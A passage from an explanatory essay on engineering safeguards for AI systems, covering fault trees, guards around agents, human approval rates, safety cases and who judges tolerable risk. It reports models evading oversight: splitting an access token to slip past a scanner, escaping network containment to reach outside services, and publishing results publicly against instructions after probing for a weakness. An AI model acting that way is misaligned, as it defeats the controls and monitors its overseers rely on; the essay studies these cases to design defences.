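or 250 databases a day, while the original tree gave one. More precise figures for the check and the employee would not have revealed this. Once an analyst has thought of the missing route, however, the tree shows immediately that it matters more than everything else in the diagram. That is a good reason to keep drawing fault trees, even for someone who agrees with Leveson about the total at the top.

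The US military uses a compromise. According to a Defense Department handbook quoted in Smith (2018), *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, software errors in a fault tree "must be set to a value of one" unless analysis supports a lower value. Without such analysis, the analyst assumes that the software always fails and calculates how much protection the rest of the system provides. This is too pessimistic as a forecast, but it prevents developers from lowering the calculated failure probability with a guess.

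In Smith's example of an imaginary missile launcher, the probability of an accidental launch was about 1 in a million when the probability of software failure was set to 1. With a more optimistic guess of 0.1, it fell to about 4 in a trillion. This tenfold change in one assumption made the launcher look more than 250,000 times safer because the tree contained several software failures and multiplied their probabilities as if they were independent.

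In the database tree, the agent and the automated check are both software. If the analyst sets both failure probabilities to 1, the employee is the only remaining protection. Smith assumes that operators make an error 1 time in 1,000, but Anthropic's testers approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands. The comparison is not exact, because the testers' task differed from that of an operator who responds to an alarm with a prescribed action, but the result is still a strong reason for the company not to rely on approval alone.

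A backup that the agent's credentials cannot reach would help more. If restoring it fails at most 1 time in 100, the company loses at most a hundredth of the databases it would lose without the backup, however badly the agent and the check perform. This assumes that someone notices the deletion before the next backup replaces the last good copy. Testing for that failure rate is practical, because by the rule of three the company needs only 300 restorations without a failure.

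## Limiting the system and arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

A backup that the software agent cannot reach limits the damage even if nobody knows how often the agent fails. Embedded engineers often handle an unpredictable component the same way, by assuming that it may do anything and surrounding it with a guard simple enough to check thoroughly.

### A guard on an aircraft

When the angle between a wing and the oncoming air becomes too large, the air stops following the wing's upper surface and the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. Flight tests establish the stall angle, and a small vane on the fuselage measures the current angle. Suppose an AI autopilot flies an aircraft whose wing stalls at 15 degrees. A guard passes on all the autopilot's commands while the angle is below 12 degrees. Above that, it blocks any command that would raise the nose and lowers the nose if necessary.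 The guard works the same way regardless of why the autopilot issued a command, and its program is short enough for engineers to verify by ordinary methods.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends this approach for AI in general, in contrast to trying to make the AI itself trustworthy through training and testing. Engineers usually justify confidence in critical software by understanding how it works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for learned models at present. They would therefore trust the model as little as possible and focus their effort on the system around it.

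The aircraft's guard works because the boundary is an angle, which the vane can measure. The guard must also be independent of the autopilot. If the autopilot could change the 12-degree limit, or supplied the guard's estimate of the angle, one error could make both fail. The guard needs enough time to act. If the nose rises by 2 degrees a second, the 3-degree margin lasts 1.5 seconds, so a guard that takes 2 seconds to respond is too slow. Finally, there must be a safe state that the guard can bring the system to. A boiler can be left to cool, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its guard must bring it to a smaller angle.

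A guard can itself cause an accident. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function called MCAS lowered the nose when the measured angle of attack was too large. It relied on a single sensor, and false readings made it repeatedly force down the noses of two aircraft. They crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Simple guards are also crude. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car whose main system recognises a cardboard box on the road and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency backup detects only an obstruction and slams on the brakes. They suggest adding a layer between the two, as in nuclear plants. A plant's control system runs the reactor efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the others fail. Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's strictest safety target, and the limitation system makes disruptive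 shutdowns rarer.

### Guards for the software agent

Some of the software agent's boundaries are as easy to measure as the angle of a wing. The company can place a small program between the agent and each of its tools:

| Tool | Limit that a simple program can enforce | Harm still possible within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spend money | $500 a day | A useless purchase for $499 |
| Change a database | 100 records an hour, with a day's delay before any deletion | 100 wrong addresses |
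| Run a command | Only on two servers with no connection to the update service | A faulty program on one of those servers |
| Send a message | Only to suppliers on a list | A customer's medical order in a message to a listed supplier |

If the company checks its accounts once a week, the spending limit caps the loss at 7 × $500 = $3,500, however badly the agent behaves. This calculation doesn't require a failure probability. The limit on messages protects the company much less, because the harm depends on a message's content, which a list of addresses doesn't restrict.

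The agent must also be unable to change or bypass the limits. For example, the bank should enforce the spending limit. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a code that grants access. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them when its program ran. The scanner could detect a complete token in the text, but the hazard was the use of the token. A company can prevent that use more reliably by keeping the token out of the agent's reach.

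Isolation can fail through connections that nobody thinks of as exits. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal service that supplies software components before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They also wrote files to the service as messages to one another. A company's network has far more such routes than a boiler has pipes, and the guard has to cover all of them.

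Delaying deletions gives the company time to act, but a safe state is harder to find. If the company stops the agent halfway through moving records to a new database, some customers may be in both databases and others in neither. Programmers can avoid this with transactions, which save a group of changes only if all of them succeed. But nobody can undo a message that a supplier has read, and stopping the agent doesn't retract a false pressure limit that the schools' boilers have received. For the boilers, a safe state requires a spring-loaded valve in each school as well as a switch at the company.

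#### OpenAI's measures of November 2026

OpenAI has applied several of these ideas to its own research. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, distinguishes between research, internal use and public release. During research, the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access because, according to 日本時事新聞, it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. It restricts what each model may access, separates the model's work from the underlying computer and blocks the whole cluster's internet connection. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break through these barriers.

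OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central stop system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the stop system itself goes down, much as a spring can close a valve when the power fails. The stop takes effect where the model's output is produced, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

Thirty-five seconds is short compared with the time it may take to discover a problem. On 20 September 2026, a model in training used a gap in the network's filters to send a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, however, and nobody ended the run by hand until two and a half hours later.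 For an agent that issues one command every five seconds, the possible delays amount to:

- 15 minutes until the alert: 180 commands
- 35 seconds until the output stops: 7 commands
- two and a half hours without a working stop: 1,800 commands

The faster switch therefore addresses the part of the delay that went wrong in September, but the agent could still do a lot before anyone noticed. A program it had already started could also keep running after the model's output stopped.

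These safeguards require additional computing power. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

The barriers also weaken as a model becomes more useful. When OpenAI's staff begin using a model for ordinary work, it can access the internet and the company's messages and source code, so the company relies more on the model's training and on monitoring. The same is true of an agent that looks for lost orders, because it can't do the job without access to live records.

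### People as guards

Companies often make an employee the last safeguard before a dangerous command. The employee is independent of the agent in principle, and refusing the command is usually a safe state. How often people actually refuse is a separate question. In Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent, described above, the testers refused 13.6 per cent of clearly dangerous commands. As a safety function, their approval would have reduced the risk by a factor of only

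1 ÷ (1 − 0.136) ≈ 1.16

The lowest safety integrity level requires reducing risk by a factor of at least 10, so the testers would have had to refuse at least 90 per cent of the commands. Even early in a session, when they refused the most, they reduced risk by a factor of only about 1.2. Paid testers may care less about a database than its owner does, so a company's own employees might do better. But the company would need evidence from its own staff before relying on them to reduce risk by a factor of 10.

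Asking people less often may help if something else selects the right cases. OpenAI added a monitor to its long-running model that follows the whole session, pauses it if the model seems to be bypassing a limit, and asks the user whether to continue. The user then has one suspicious case to examine instead of hundreds of routine requests. OpenAI does not report how often users wrongly allow a paused session to continue, so it is unclear whether their judgement improves or they only make fewer decisions.

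It also matters what happens if nobody responds. In the September incident, a person saw the alert quickly, but the run continued because the automatic stop had failed. According to The Next Web, OpenAI has a rule that a run stops if staff cannot clear an alert in time. The company with the software agent can use the same default for deletions, so that the records stay in place if the employee doesn't respond.

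Approval works best when the employee has to check something specific against an independent source. For example, the company could ask the employee to type the name of the database and the number of records that should remain after a deletion, using figures from the database instead of the agent's summary. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so it is practical only for rare and serious actions. It is reasonable to guess that this would catch more errors, but the company would have to test it.

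### No instrument for a safe conversation

A guard for the advice chatbot has no sensor like the aircraft's vane. A user who writes "I've sorted out my things and I feel calm now" could have just moved house or could be planning to die, and the chatbot may have no other information to tell which.

A company can train a classifier, a second model that estimates whether someone is in danger, but the classifier reads the same messages as the chatbot. Bloomfield and Rushby warn about this arrangement in self-driving cars, where neither the main system nor its guard will brake if they share a picture of the road that leaves out a pedestrian. They say engineers cannot fully assure a guard that itself depends on AI, although it may still be useful.

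Even an accurate classifier would often be wrong because most users are not in danger. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent gives 1,500 people in a million. Suppose the classifier detects 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

correct alarms: 1,500 × 0.95 = 1,425

false alarms: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985

About seven of every eight people it flags are not in danger, and it misses 75 people who are. If each alarm ended the conversation, the chatbot would cut off thousands of people who had only mentioned a sad film or a difficult week, along with the people correctly identified as being in danger.

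Finding a safe state for the chatbot is especially difficult. Unlike a boiler that has been shut down, a chatbot that stops replying can still do harm, because it may leave someone alone in a crisis. The nearest equivalent to a safe state is a short message, written by clinicians, that gives the number of an emergency service and invites the person to keep talking. The model can't add errors to this message, but some people will ignore it, and showing it repeatedly may make them stop writing. The chatbot has no tools, so it can't hand the conversation to a person or call for help.

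A better response to uncertain alarms could be modelled on the nuclear plant's middle layer. After a weak sign of danger, the chatbot could ask a direct question and avoid advice about medicines, keeping the clinicians' message for stronger signs. A false alarm would then burden the user very little. However, the chatbot would still lack the plant's most important layer, a shutdown system that engineers can trust to detect when it is needed.

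The company can build stronger guards by narrowing what the chatbot does. A simple program can block any reply that contains a medicine's name and a dose, although it would also block many correct answers. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly say that a system for medical advice has no need to ask its language model how to make chemical weapons, and that its designers should make this impossible. Such restrictions help a general chatbot less because its users want to ask about almost anything.

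### Building a safety case

Guards reduce the risk, but someone still has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, developers often support that decision with a safety case, an argument that the system is safe enough. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), companies could use safety cases to regulate themselves, and governments could use them to regulate companies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) stresses that the argument must be defensible and concern a particular context of use.

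A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this boiler is acceptably safe in this school". Its writers divide the claim into smaller ones that together imply it, until evidence can support each of them directly. Bloomfield and Rushby add that reviewers should look for doubts, meaning facts that would make a step in the argument fail even if the evidence for it is correct. For example, a thousand successful tests of the boiler's relief valve support the claim that it opens at 2.6 bar, but they would prove little if the manufacturer had since changed the spring.

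#### A case for the software agent

For the agent, the company might claim: "The agent cannot deprive us of our customer records for more than a day." The argument could rest on three smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot change the backups | The list of its credentials, and failed attempts by hired testers | An administrator may grant a new credential |
| The company can restore the records within a day | 300 restorations without a failure | The live system may have grown since the tests |
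| Someone notices the damage while a good copy still exists | Hourly counts of records, and copies kept for 90 days | An error may change records without changing their number |

The main attraction of Bloomfield and Rushby's approach is that the argument does not depend on the agent behaving well. It would hold for a careless agent, and largely for a hostile one.

Its weakest step is noticing the damage. Suppose the agent enters 20 wrong delivery addresses a day. The number of records stays the same, so the hourly count doesn't reveal the errors. After 90 days there are 1,800 wrong addresses, and the last copy from before the errors is about to be deleted. The company could strengthen this step by comparing a random sample of addresses with the original orders every week. It would then have to show that the sample is large enough to reveal such errors before that copy is deleted.

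The case also covers only one loss. The agent could satisfy every line of the table and still send confidential records to a supplier, so the company needs a separate argument for each hazard on its list.

#### A case for the advice chatbot

The chatbot's developer might claim: "For people in distress, using the chatbot does not increase the risk of death." This argument also needs three steps:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
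|---|---|---|
| The chatbot recognises that a person is in danger | Test conversations that clinicians have judged | Clinicians disagree, and real people may write differently |
| It then replies as clinicians recommend | Scores for its replies in tests | The model may recognise a test |
| Such replies do not leave people at greater risk | Follow-up of users who consent to it | Users who consent may differ from those who don't |

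The last claim is the weakest, and the others are of little use without it. Even a large study might not settle it. If 1 person in 10,000 would die during the study anyway, a group of 10,000 has one expected death. If the chatbot doubled the risk, the expected number would be two. But a group with one expected death has two or more by chance about a quarter of the time:

1 − 2*e*⁻¹ ≈ 0.26

The developer could study outcomes that occur more often, such as whether people contacted a doctor or a friend. This would provide evidence sooner, but the developer would also have to argue that these contacts lead to fewer deaths.

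*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), from the University of York, proposes a whole-system structure for safety cases, covering both narrow and general-purpose AI. The whole system matters in the chatbot example because the most uncertain claim is about the people who use the chatbot, while the first two claims involve its own behaviour.

#### How far OpenAI has adopted safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. A safety case usually concerns whether a system is safe to deploy. OpenAI wants documentation during training, a stage at which its models have already caused incidents.

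The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each new level of ability. A document called a safety case may therefore contain much weaker evidence than the name suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise AI developers for speaking of existential risk, which would call for stronger assurance than aircraft software needs, while relying on methods as weak as testing and simulated attacks. Readers should therefore check the evidence behind each claim before they are reassured by the format.

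### What reopens the case

A safety case applies to the system and the circumstances it describes. If the company replaces the agent's model, the claim about the backups may still hold because it depends on credentials, but any claim about how often the agent makes errors needs new tests. If the agent gains an email account, the system needs a new hazard analysis even if the model stays the same. New users can also make a new analysis necessary, even if the software doesn't change. For example, different problems may arise when a school gives its pupils a chatbot that was tested with adults.

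An incident also reopens the case, even if nobody suffers harm. During limited internal use of its long-running model, OpenAI found behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. Previous models usually gave up at a barrier, but this one kept looking for a way around it. Once, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its closed environment so that it could publish results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only in the company's internal messages. OpenAI suspended access, turned the observed failures into tests, trained the model to remember instructions better and added the monitor for whole sessions.

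OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. According to OpenAI, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and all those they missed were of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every program the model was permitted to stop on the machine. It had no effect only because it timed out. An aviation investigator would probably treat it as a near miss and ask what would have happened if the command had run. The low-severity rating may still be fair if the machine held nothing important, but the safety case should include the reason for the rating.

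Bloomfield and Rushby recommend watching for warning signs before an incident occurs. If the safety case for a self-driving car assumes that it keeps one metre away from pedestrians, engineers can count how often it comes closer. Frequent violations show that something is wrong even if the car has hit nobody. Similarly, the company could count how often the guards block the software agent's commands, and the chatbot's developer could count how often people in danger ignore its advice to seek help.

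#### Learning from a limited release

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so developers need limited releases in which they can watch the model closely and withdraw it. Aircraft makers also learn from experience in service, but they start with much stronger evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are already 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults, *n* hours of testing without a failure make another 10*n* hours without a failure likely. Ten thousand hours of testing could therefore support the first 100,000 hours in service. Those hours then support a larger release the following year.

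Without such prior confidence, a clean record predicts much less. Suppose that before testing, every failure probability *p* between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. After *n* tasks without a failure, the probability that the next *n* tasks will also be free of failures is

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)²ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1) ≈ 1/2

So an agent that has completed 10,000 tasks without a loss has only about an even chance of completing another 10,000 without one. A company can improve these odds with guards it understands, but it can't get the aircraft maker's tenfold advantage just by calling the release to its first customers limited.

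Early users also bear more of the uncertainty. Koopman criticizes the method in general for this, but accepts it where engineers have good reasons to be confident at the start. Limiting the number of users limits the harm only if the model's access is limited too. The early users of OpenAI's long-running model were inside the company, but its results still reached a public website.

### Who decides which risk is tolerable

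All these arguments end with a judgement that the remaining risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where what is tolerable depends on society's current values. In the boiler example, the school and its regulator tolerate one death in 1,500 years. The manufacturer can propose this figure but does not make the final decision.

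Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects that AI developers now have that power over their own products. They choose which risks to track, set the thresholds for requiring safeguards, and judge whether their safeguards are sufficient. Singhal therefore thinks that what developers call safety is closer to security, which means enforcing a boundary that its owner has drawn. A model may stay within its developer's boundary and still pose an unacceptable risk to the people who use it or the equipment it is connected to.

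OpenAI's procedure fits much of this description. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The company does not deploy a model with abilities it classes as High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Unlike the target for the boiler, this wording does not specify how many deaths or destroyed databases would be too many.

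Developers can answer that they know their models better than anyone else and often discover a new kind of failure before a regulator could write a rule about it. They can also point out that the limits they set themselves sometimes delay their work. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. The company paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

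They do not set all the rules themselves, either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* connects the company's risk assessments to a California law and the EU's AI Act. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments.

Singhal accepts that existing frameworks consider how people will use a model and that starting with the model's abilities is reasonable, but objects to where the process ends. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them, but following a framework with a weak threshold does not make the threshold stricter. Outside evaluation helps only partly. An evaluator can establish that an attack succeeds in 4 per cent of attempts, but somebody still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

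Singhal's own remedy is also open to question. Developers who keep their methods secret would have to prove that their model had not caused a reported harm, while those who register their methods with a public authority would be assessed against a recognised standard. Such proof could be impossible for the advice chatbot, because nobody knows what a person would have done without it. If developers lost every such dispute, they might turn away all users in distress, including those whom the chatbot would have helped.

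The objection is more persuasive in holding that someone outside the company should be able to reject the risk. A regulator can reject a risk of one death in 10 years without knowing more about a boiler than its manufacturer does. The schools that receive the software agent's updates have a strong claim to be consulted, since they bear the risk of an explosion while the company saves the cost of a programmer.

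The chatbot presents a harder choice because it benefits and harms the same group of people. Suppose a chatbot prevented 100 deaths a year and contributed to 5. Society accepts similar trade-offs with some medicines, after trials, with warnings and under doctors' supervision. Society has not yet decided whether to accept them from a product that people also use for recipes and tax questions, and the developer cannot settle that by measuring the two numbers more accurately.
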